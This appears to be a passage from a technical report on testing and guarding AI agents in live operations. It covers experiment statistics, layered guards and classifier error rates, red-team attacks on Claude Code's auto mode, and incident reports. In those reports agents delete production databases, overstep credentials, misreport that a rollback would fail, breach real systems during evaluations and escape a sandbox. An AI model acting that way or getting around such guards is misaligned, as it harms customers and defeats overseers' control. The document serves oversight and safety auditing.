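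After five rounds in eight days, the agent's last version raised the value of sales by 4.8%, with an interval from 2.4% to 7.3%. A version that human experts had tuned for 14 days raised it by 2.7%, with an interval from −0.2% to 5.6%. The agent's version very likely increased sales, but the evidence that it beat the experts' version is weak. The difference is 2.2 points, with an interval from about −1.6 to 5.9 if the two estimates are independent.

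Jiang and colleagues also emphasize "positive gains across all guardrail metrics", the measures that a change must not harm, but the intervals for all four metrics include zero. Sales across the whole platform rose by an estimated 0.2%, with an interval from −0.4% to 0.8%, so some of the 4.8% may be purchases that people would otherwise have made elsewhere in the app.

YouTube gives its agent more control over the experiment. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes changes to the recommendation model, assigns live traffic to the promising ones and ends experiments that fall behind. People supply the initial idea and review the final metrics. The effects are tiny but precisely measured. For example, a new definition of the model's objective improved one measure by 0.17%, with an interval from 0.13% to 0.22%.

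The agent can run roughly 100 experiments a week. If 100 changes had no effect, two or three would still appear beneficial at the usual 95% level, so someone needs to account for the number of attempts. The 0.17% result is too far from zero to be one of these false positives, but results close to the threshold are worth testing in a second trial.

Other reports leave out the information needed to judge this. *RecSys Factory* (2026) reports gains of 10% to 31% across seven user groups at one business, but acknowledges that it has no uncertainty intervals within the groups and doesn't correct for testing several groups. Meta is more cautious about what it delegates. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta's agent for product experiments finds and checks results but leaves the launch decision to people.

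### How many incidents a trial needs

A company with millions of users can detect a change of 0.17%. An operations team has incidents instead, and far fewer of them. Suppose engineers' repairs fail in 10% of incidents, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting that an agent lowers this to 8%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of incidents in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

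The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The bracket with the failure rates measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the team divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of incidents needed.

| Failure rate with the agent, against 10% without | Incidents per arm | Duration at 40 incidents a month |
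|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3,200 | 13 years |
| 5% | 430 | 22 months |
| 2% | 135 | 7 months |

No agent would stay the same for 13 years. The table is also based on sending half of the incidents to the agent, which is more than a small part of the system. If only one incident in twenty went to the agent, detecting the fall from 10% to 8% would take about 30,700 incidents, or 64 years. Sending the agent fewer incidents limits the harm it can do, but the team then takes longer to learn whether it helps.

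A trial that compares times to mitigate instead of counting failures may still need too many incidents. Suppose about two thirds of incidents take between 0.4 and 2.7 times the typical time. Detecting a 10% reduction like Google's would then take roughly 1,400 incidents per arm, which is nearly six years of incidents for a team that has 40 a month. Most teams, unlike Google, have too few incidents for this.

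Smaller teams could pool their incidents or test one frequent action, such as restarting a particular service. Narya had more data to work with, because Azure's mitigation system handles hundreds to thousands of requests a day. A team with 40 incidents a month can still use canaries to catch large damage, but it has reason to doubt any claim that the agent slightly improved its results.

### Interference between units

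These calculations also assume no interference, which is often unrealistic for incidents. If an agent handles half the incidents, engineers have more time for the other half, so the control group also improves and the trial understates the benefit. If the agent instead uses up the spare servers, the control group gets worse and the agent looks better than it is.

Narya had both kinds of connection between nodes. A virtual machine moved off a failing node can be interrupted again on its new node, so the team also counted interruptions there. Blocking nodes also reduces the capacity available to everyone, which the interruption rate doesn't measure. Narya therefore limits how many nodes it can block for the same reason at one time in a cluster.

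A more general solution is to randomize larger units. A team could let the agent handle every incident in some regions and none in others, or switch it on and off in alternate weeks. Effects could then spread within a region or a week without reaching the other group. But incidents in the same region resemble one another, so each adds less information. With 20 incidents per region and a correlation of 0.1 between them, a trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many incidents, so the 13-year trial would take almost 40 years.

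### Repeated checking and delayed harm

If a team stops a trial the first time a difference reaches the 5% significance level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 19% with 10 evenly spaced checks and about 25% with 20. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the checks, so that each of 10 checks uses a 0.5% level. Other methods are more efficient, and some remain valid however often the team checks.

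Narya's A/B procedure is open to this criticism. It uses ordinary significance tests and adopts an action once the result is significant, which probably produced some false winners. But the team continues to monitor the chosen action and runs a new trial if interruptions rise, so it can correct a mistake.

A team shouldn't wait for statistical significance before stopping a change that seems to be doing damage, for example when customers can't pay. A fixed limit such as "stop at 20 errors" is better. Frequent checks against that limit will stop some harmless changes, but that is usually less damaging than letting a harmful one continue.

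Some harm takes longer than the trial to appear, so Narya waits 10 to 30 days before evaluating an action. For example, if a node returns to service after 15 days, the team needs another two weeks to see whether it fails again. In one comparison, a bandit that waited for the full results reduced interruptions by 8.5%, while one that learned from immediately visible interruptions reduced them by 7.1%.

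An outcome measure can also miss the harm entirely. The Narya team found that some decisions hurt customers in ways the interruption rate didn't include, so it began to monitor support tickets as well. If the checkout agent made a rollback that sped up payments but charged some people twice, the rollback would pass any canary that measured only speed and errors. The duplicate charges might go unnoticed until customers saw their bank statements.

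### Actions that can't be undone

A canary offers limited protection against actions that a rollback can't reverse, such as deleting customer records or sending refunds. Limiting a change to a few servers also doesn't guarantee that the damage will be small, because one server may be able to write to a database that all the servers use.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends identifying such actions before the canary begins and preparing compensating steps, such as reclaiming a mistaken refund. When an action has no good compensating step, it is safer to leave the tool out of the canary and require approval for each use.

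Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. In Narya's storage-timeout trial, cascading failures caused 106 interruptions on a single node in the untreated group. The bandit then became much less likely to choose to do nothing, but customers had already lost their connections.

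## Automatic execution behind guards

Guarded automatic mode has no canary to limit the damage, so its safety depends on the checks between the agent's decision and the live system. One check is rarely enough. For example, if the checkout agent asks to roll back all twenty servers, a fixed rule can confirm that the agent is allowed to use the rollback tool, but not that version 41 still works with the current database.

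### The layers between a decision and its effect

| Layer | Checkout example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | The agent can roll back checkout but can't log in to the payment database | Damage within checkout |
| Fixed deny rules | No agent may delete a database, whatever the reason | The same effect by a route the rule doesn't name |
| Dry run | List the servers that would change | Effects that appear only under real traffic |
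| State-aware risk check | Refuse if another deployment is under way | Conditions nobody thought to include |
| Rate limit | One server every five minutes | A single action that does all the damage |
| Verification afterwards | Confirm that test payments go through | Harm that appears later or that nobody measures |
| Emergency stop | An engineer halts every agent at once | Whatever has already happened |

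Credentials are the most dependable layer because they still restrict the agent if it gets around the others. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say Google's agents must not run with their developers' standing access, because one bad prompt could then bring down services worldwide. Each agent receives access only when it needs it and has its own identity, so the logs show whether an agent or a person made a change.

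A deny rule is safer than an instruction in the conversation. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", its automatic check will block pushes. But the check rereads that instruction from the conversation each time, so the instruction may be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic's documentation therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. According to *Choose a permission mode*, deny rules apply even in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

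Rate limits give the later layers time to work. If the agent can change only one checkout server every five minutes and an engineer presses the emergency stop after twelve minutes, the agent has changed three servers instead of twenty. Verification can also trigger an automatic undo, as in STRATUS.

Adding a check helps most when it uses different information from the others. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. But if both read only the text of a command, they will probably miss many of the same actions. A check of the database's current version could catch a dangerous rollback whose text looks harmless.

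### One action through Google's gateway

At Google, an agent called AI Operator investigates an alert and chooses a fix but can't carry it out directly. A separate service called Actus plans, checks and executes the fix.

To drain a cell, AI Operator picks the drain tool from a list that Actus has filtered for the situation and submits a request. Actus fills in the missing parameters and turns the request into an exact plan. It then performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for conflicting actions already under way. For a drain, Google's design also requires a check that the remaining cells have enough capacity and a global limit on the rate of such actions.

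Google's risk assessment covers current deployments, other incidents, the time of day, and how much more the service can fail before it misses its reliability target. If the risk is high or the system is behaving unusually, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. The same agent can therefore be in guarded automatic mode at one time and approval-required mode at another.

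After the drain, Actus keeps querying the infrastructure to check whether the action succeeded. AI Operator waits for a set period. If the alert clears, it stops. Otherwise, it investigates again and looks for another fix. If it can't find the cause or the situation is outside its limits, it passes its notes to an engineer.

Some of these checks establish less than they may seem to. An open incident shows that something needs fixing, but not that a drain will fix it. An alert can also clear while the fault remains, as it would for a while if the leaking checkout service were restarted.

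Google lets AI Operator act without approval only in minor incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the aim is to automate the response to routine problems, such as a local shortage of capacity or a known temporary task failure. AI Operator's design is better documented than its error rates. It has run in thousands of incidents, but their paper doesn't give the number in which it acted without approval, or how often Actus refused or downgraded a request.

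Engineers can also override the whole system with a "Red Button", which can pause actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from every agent. Withdrawing L3 is the mildest option, because agents can still investigate and propose changes. Pausing an action halfway could cause problems, for example by leaving eight checkout servers on version 41 and twelve on version 42, so pausing seems worth practicing before an emergency.

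### A language model as the guard

Google's safety checks rely mainly on fixed rules and measurements. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second language model, called a classifier, to judge actions that fixed rules don't settle.

Each action first goes through the user's allow, ask and deny rules. Most reading and most edits to files in the working directory then pass automatically, and the classifier checks the rest. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's earlier actions, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to allow something dangerous, or the results of the agent's tools, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

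Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Later versions give the classifier some of the missing facts from a trusted source. For example, before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

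By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, database migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to shared infrastructure. It also blocks switching production features on or off and removing servers from a cluster. This list includes most of the fixes an operations agent might propose. The classifier would probably block the checkout rollback unless the user had clearly asked for it or an administrator had changed the rules.

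The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reconsiders only the actions that the first flagged, and reasons before it decides. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account gives the error rates after each stage:

| Test | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from employees' work) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
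| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of misses. That may be a good tradeoff for programming, where a false alarm every dozen actions would be very frustrating. A team whose agent makes three changes a day to a payment system might prefer to use only the stricter first stage and have a person review what it flags.

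In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In some sessions, such as overnight runs, there may be no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended those sessions when they reached the limit. According to later documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working, so a team that relied on the session ending as an emergency stop would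 have lost that safeguard.

### What outside tests add

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode by inserting synthetic dangerous actions into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were, and it cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

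In a second outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack agents in auto mode succeeded. The attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, so by the rule of three the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 4%. The test also provides little evidence about the guard, because the same models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks with auto mode off. New attacks may succeed more often. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a researcher named Rehberger later succeeded in three of five, three of five and four of five runs.

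The guard did much worse when instructions were ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks that left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 70% of those it should have blocked and blocked 32% of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the tasks were very different. The higher figures may be the better warning for an operations team, whose members could plausibly give an agent an instruction as vague as "clean up the old jobs".

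Yang and colleagues measured the 54% miss rate on the same tasks but with a later version of Claude Code and different models, so it isn't clear how much the guard itself improved. The result also varies from run to run. The classifier originally missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions, then 10 and 16 when they resubmitted the same actions twice without carrying them out.

With a stronger model as the classifier, misses fell from 10 to 1. However, the stronger model had refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. Wrongly blocked actions in another test rose from 23 to 134 out of 224, so a comparison based only on misses would have favored the broken guard.

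Stating the limits explicitly worked much better. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request defining its scope, for example that the agent could delete only a certain user's files for a certain project in the development environment. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. When three different agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, so a team that has to work out its own limits would probably do less well. Even so, adding such sentences takes little work and is worth trying before buying or building a better guard.

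### What the results can establish

The results of a guarded trial depend on both the agent and its guards, and their effects can be hard to separate. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, included Claude's auto mode, whose classifier isn't available as a standalone product. The researchers therefore had to get Claude to propose each test action and then record what auto mode did. Claude never proposed some of the actions, so auto mode was tested on fewer actions than the other defenses.

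Blocked actions leave another gap because they have no observed outcome. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, the guards allow 900, and 855 of those work. The success rate is 95% for the changes that ran. Without the guards, the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 85.5%, if all 100 blocked changes would have failed, to 95.5%, if all of them would have worked.

This is the same bias as selection by the approver, but inverse weighting can't correct it where a fixed rule blocks every change of a certain kind.

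Sometimes there's little doubt about what a block prevented. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and tear down training jobs on hundreds of chips. Most blocks are less clear. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of recent sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁵), so false alarms alone could explain Gusto's figure. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that the blocks made sense, which is some evidence that they weren't all false alarms, but the engineer had seen only a few of them.

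Changing a guard also changes the system under test. Anthropic's documentation lists new default blocks in seven versions of Claude Code between 2.1.195 and 2.1.261. Other updates loosened the rules, for example by allowing more direct changes to a project's main branch. The classifier's model also changed, from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. If an agent's failure rate fell over those months, its owners couldn't credit the agent without checking what the guards had started to block. The run manifest should therefore record the version and rules of every guard, and a change to any of them should start a new phase of the experiment.

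A record of 1,000 changes with no blocks and no accidents is also ambiguous. The agent may be careful, its guards may be broken, or the incidents may have been too easy to test either. The last explanation is especially likely where the agent acts alone only in minor incidents, as at Google. A clean record in minor incidents supports letting the agent do more work of the same kind without approval, but it's weak evidence about critical incidents.

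### How to audit a guard

A team first needs a complete log of blocked proposals. Each entry should include the exact proposal, the state of the system, the guard and rule that blocked it, and what the agent did next. The agent's next action matters because a blocked agent usually tries something else. If a guard blocks a rollback of twenty servers at once and the agent then rolls them back one by one, the block changed only how the fix happened.

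The list of recent denials that Claude Code shows users may be incomplete, since it omits actions blocked because the classifier returned no usable answer. In most sessions, Claude Code also shows a fixed phrase instead of the classifier's reason.

Experts can then grade a random sample of allowed and blocked proposals without knowing which were which. Google already sends a varied sample of incidents to experts to check its reference answers, and the same method would work for guards. Here is an invented example with 10,000 proposals:

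| Guard's decision | Proposals | Graded | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 9,500 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 190 |
| Blocked | 500 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 300 |

The guard missed an estimated 190 of 490 harmful proposals, or 39%. The graded sample alone contains 4 misses among 124 harmful proposals, or 3%. This raw rate is too low because the sample includes 40% of the blocked proposals but only about 2% of the allowed ones.

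The 39% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on only four harmful cases among the allowed proposals. The true rate could be roughly 15% to 61%. If the team graded 2,000 allowed proposals and again found 2% harmful, the range would narrow to about 31% to 46%. Experts should therefore spend most of their time grading actions that the guard allowed, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

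Experts still have to guess what a blocked action would have done. For actions that could do little damage, a team could let a small random share of blocked proposals run. This would provide real outcomes and make inverse weighting possible again. The team could also run blocked proposals in a sandbox.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a guard with a built-in sandbox. Caper runs each command in an isolated container before deciding whether to allow it, so it observes the effects even of commands it blocks. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect, and a separate model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If not, it restores the container to its earlier state.

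The same command can be safe in one project and destructive in another. A routine "clean" command might delete only temporary files or delete the source code, depending on a script. A guard that checks only the command would miss the difference. On tasks with harm hidden in such scripts, agents caused harm in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% with six other systems. On a more general benchmark, the figures were 6.7% and at least 14.8%.

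The approach suits live operations less well. Running a script in a container with no network access can show that it would delete configuration files, but not how customers' traffic would respond to a drained cell. Caper also can't undo effects outside the container, so it keeps the network off.

Wu and colleagues also have a good test for false alarms. Each of their 102 dangerous tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless script behind it. Caper blocked 1% of the twins. Guards that read only text tended to treat both tasks in a pair the same way, so they could catch a dangerous task only by blocking its twin as well.

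An operations team could test a guard by planting similar pairs of requests in its queue, one harmless and one dangerous, and keeping all of the planted requests from running. It might test its approvers in the same way with wrong proposals. One pair might be two identical requests to roll checkout back to version 41, the first made when that version works with the current database and the second when it doesn't. Suppose one guard blocks 27 of 30 dangerous requests and 3 of 30 harmless ones, while another blocks 27 and 26. Both block 90% of the dangerous requests, but the second guard hardly distinguishes them from the harmless ones.

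The team also needs to measure effects without relying on the guard's log. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that a log can record a block even though the unwanted effect happened. For checkout, separate monitoring should check which version each server is running and whether customers can pay, including after the guard reports blocking a change.

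## Incident reports from live systems

Few companies publish audits of their guards, but several have described how an agent damaged a live system. The people involved or established news organizations have documented four cases well enough to examine in detail. All four involve coding tools rather than operations agents responding to an alarm, but an operations agent with the same access could do the same damage.

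### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software and the company hosts it. He had worked with the agent for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive. The app's database held executives' contact details. The agent could change this live database while working on the development version of the app, because Replit didn't yet automatically separate the development version from the live database.

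Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing was supposed to change. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". This was nominally approval-required mode, but both rules were only text in a conversation. No software enforced them, and the agent deleted the database during the freeze.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data, and The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. He also announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

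An enforced approval step would probably have prevented the deletion. Lemkin expected no changes, so any request to make one would have looked wrong to him.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, was interrupted in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarizes the newspaper's account, in which the agent chose to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never published its internal report. The agent's instructions are not public.

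Amazon blames user error, saying that someone misconfigured a role (a set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also says no customers contacted it about the interruption.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to in the headlines. The agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and an overly broad role may have allowed it to. Amazon doesn't deny that AI tools were involved but calls their involvement a coincidence. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have.

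It's also unclear whether anyone approved the change. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default and that users configure what it may do. Someone may have approved the deletion or changed the default, so we can't tell from this case whether an approval step failed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so presumably one person could sometimes get that access alone before.

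### DataTalks.Club's lost infrastructure

The most detailed account is *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) by Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who caused the incident. It describes how he used Claude Code in February 2026 to move a small website to AWS. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command removes whatever is on that list.

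Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as DataTalks.Club's course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. The agent advised against this, but sharing the setup saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. With the shared setup, the agent could change both systems, and Grigorev let it run Terraform commands while he watched.

The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started to build everything again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, realized something was wrong, and stopped the agent. He then told it to delete only the duplicates.

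Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare it with the current one. The agent overwrote the current file with it, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then said it would use "destroy" because that would be cleaner than deleting resources one at a time. Grigorev thought this was reasonable and let it continue. But the state file now included the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups.

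AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev accepts the blame and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and asks for confirmation, but the command ran with an option that skips the question. Confirmation might well have stopped the mistake, because Grigorev had caught another one earlier that evening from a list of resources. An hour later, with only the agent's plausible explanation to go on, he missed a much worse one. This is one person on one evening, but it fits the experiments in which approvers caught more when they saw the exact details of an action.

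### PocketOS's deleted database

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for the company when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting and recreating a storage volume.

The agent needed access and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, said the company had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting provider, and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the production database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Rental companies temporarily lost their bookings and customer records, and PocketOS got its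 data back two days later.

In its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway confirms that the token gave access to the whole account and concedes that its token-creation process didn't make the choice of access level obvious. The deletion also hid the backups, so they seemed to be gone too. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

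The agent reportedly had a rule against destructive actions without explicit permission, but like Lemkin's instructions, the rule couldn't block them. A person reading a real approval prompt might have noticed the word "delete" when the task had nothing to do with deleting. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so it didn't show that the volume held live data. A prompt on Railway's website wouldn't have helped, because the agent never used the website.

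### Credentials and backups

Approval helps only if a person notices the danger. Narrower credentials and separate backups don't depend on anyone noticing it, so it's worth asking what difference they would have made.

| Case | Narrower credentials | Backups beyond the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Access to a development database alone would have prevented the deletion | Lemkin could recover the data, despite what the agent claimed |
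| Amazon | Probably decisive, if Amazon's explanation is right | No public evidence that they mattered |
| DataTalks.Club | A separate AWS account for the new site would have protected the course platform | Could have shortened a 24-hour recovery |
| PocketOS | A token that could change only domains would have prevented the deletion | The data survived, but customers still had a 30-hour outage |

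Narrower credentials look like the stronger remedy in at least three of the four cases, whatever the execution mode. PocketOS, however, needed a token that limited which operations the agent could perform as well as where it could perform them. Abdelwahab writes that a suitable token already existed, but three of Railway's four kinds limit where a token works, to one account, one workspace or one project. A token for PocketOS's production project could presumably still have deleted that project's database.

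Backups limit permanent data loss but not the outage, and they are useful only if a team can restore them quickly. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform. Each night, software also restores the latest backup to a new database, checks that the database answers a simple query, and keeps it ready in case the live one fails.

### What a case report can establish

One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. The Replit incident showed that an agent can violate a freeze even when its instructions mention one, and the DataTalks.Club incident showed that automatic backups can be lost along with their database. Case reports are also useful for finding missing safeguards, because investigators can trace the steps backward and find where a check would have interrupted them.

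They can't show how often such failures happen or which execution mode is safer. The number of reports about a mode depends on three things:

reports = number of changes × risk per change × share of failures that become public

Suppose the press covers eight deletions by agents acting automatically and two by agents whose changes people approved. If both groups made the same number of changes and every deletion became public, automatic execution would be four times as risky per change. If the automatic agents made ten times as many changes, automatic execution would be 60% less risky. Nobody has published the number of uneventful changes, so the reports fit either conclusion.

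The share of incidents that becomes public probably also differs between modes. A founder whose agent deletes a database in nine seconds has a striking story and can blame a supplier, while someone who approved the deletion may prefer to keep quiet. People don't post about deletions they refused. Large companies may also investigate internally, and the public learned of Amazon's interruption only because people talked to a newspaper.

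Reassuring claims lack the same numbers. According to the Financial Times text in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon may well have the records to test this, but its statement doesn't compare error rates.

An agent's explanation of its own failure is also weak evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and rated the severity of its data catastrophe at 95 out of 100. A language model can produce a convincing confession on request, whether or not it describes what led to the action. The same agent had wrongly ruled out a rollback. A log of the commands it ran would be better evidence.

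Some cases are too poorly sourced to count. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes an agent that wiped a live database in July 2026 after treating it as a disposable test copy. The entry lists three reports, but the original is an anonymous Reddit post about a personal project, and the others appear to retell it. This kind of failure can happen, even if the details of the post are wrong. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that older versions of Prisma, a database tool, use a scratch database and erase it at the start of every run without asking. If someone enters the live database's address as the scratch database's, the tool erases the live data. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting a version without this feature, but has little reason to invent a flaw in the company's own product.

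The command in that case was for comparing two versions of a database's structure, so an approver who saw it without a dry run could easily have mistaken it for a harmless lookup.

Vendors' tallies need even more caution. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, and any such total depends on where the compilers looked and what they counted as damage. Researchers can use such a tally to find cases to verify, but using it to calculate a failure rate would be a mistake.

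### Checking that a test environment is isolated

Being wrong about which systems an agent can reach is just as dangerous in an experiment. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' production systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

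Unlike the database cases, this disclosure included the total number of runs examined. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real targets, or about one in 23,500. That rate can't be read as the risk of running an agent in a connected environment, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a working connection. Four of the six were also repeats of the same test against the same target.

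In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Even a company that searches its own logs carefully can miss a failure, so if a team hasn't searched, its lack of known incidents is weak evidence that none occurred.

Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. An experimenter therefore can't count on an agent to notice failed isolation and stop.

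In an operations team, a sandboxed agent would probably be most likely to reach the live system through a copied setting. For example, if the checkout team builds its sandbox from a snapshot of the live service, the snapshot may include the live database's address and password unless someone removes them. An agent trying to repair the sandbox could then change real orders. Those changes could also spoil the experiment by affecting the live incidents that the team is using for comparison.

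Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a similar leak. The company had restricted its automatic release process to two safe database commands, but an agent in a separate session picked up the production database's address from a settings file without looking for it.

Anthropic concludes that someone should have checked every internet path before the tests began and monitored the logs as they ran. A team could turn that into a few concrete checks:

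| Check | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| From inside the sandbox, try to open an outside website, look up an outside address and download a package | An open internet connection |
| Search files and settings for production addresses, passwords and tokens | A credential that someone copied or forgot |
| Put a marker in the test database, and have software refuse to start the agent unless it finds the marker | A live database in place of the test one |
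| Record outgoing traffic on a machine that the agent can't change | A connection that opens during the experiment |

The team should also run the first check from a machine with internet access, where it ought to succeed. Otherwise, the team could mistake a faulty check for perfect isolation. The team should record the results in the run manifest and repeat the checks whenever it changes the sandbox, since one new network rule can invalidate the earlier results.

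These checks find access that someone left open. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 through a previously unknown software flaw, and these checks wouldn't have stopped them. To guard against that kind of failure, a team needs both outside monitoring that can cut the connection and a sandbox with no valuable credentials.

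## Choosing a mode for each kind of action and changing it later

The agents in these incidents also did plenty of harmless work under the same settings. Lemkin's agent wrote code for days before it deleted the database. Settings that were tolerable for one kind of action were disastrous for another, so a team needs to choose a mode for each class of action rather than for the whole agent. A class here is one operation on one kind of target within stated limits, such as "roll back checkout by one version".

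*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a handbook for software teams, contrasts restarting a service with rotating a credential (replacing a password or key that many programs share). Restarting again can often fix a bad restart, but a bad rotation can lock out the people who would fix it. Hundreds of successful restarts are therefore no evidence that an agent can rotate credentials safely.

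The kind of action an agent takes can affect risk more than its execution mode does. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how reversible they are. Based on the actions alone, they rate an unsupervised agent that only reads data as less risky than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval.

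### When approval pays

Approval is worth its cost when

p × c × H > delay + attention + good actions wrongly refused

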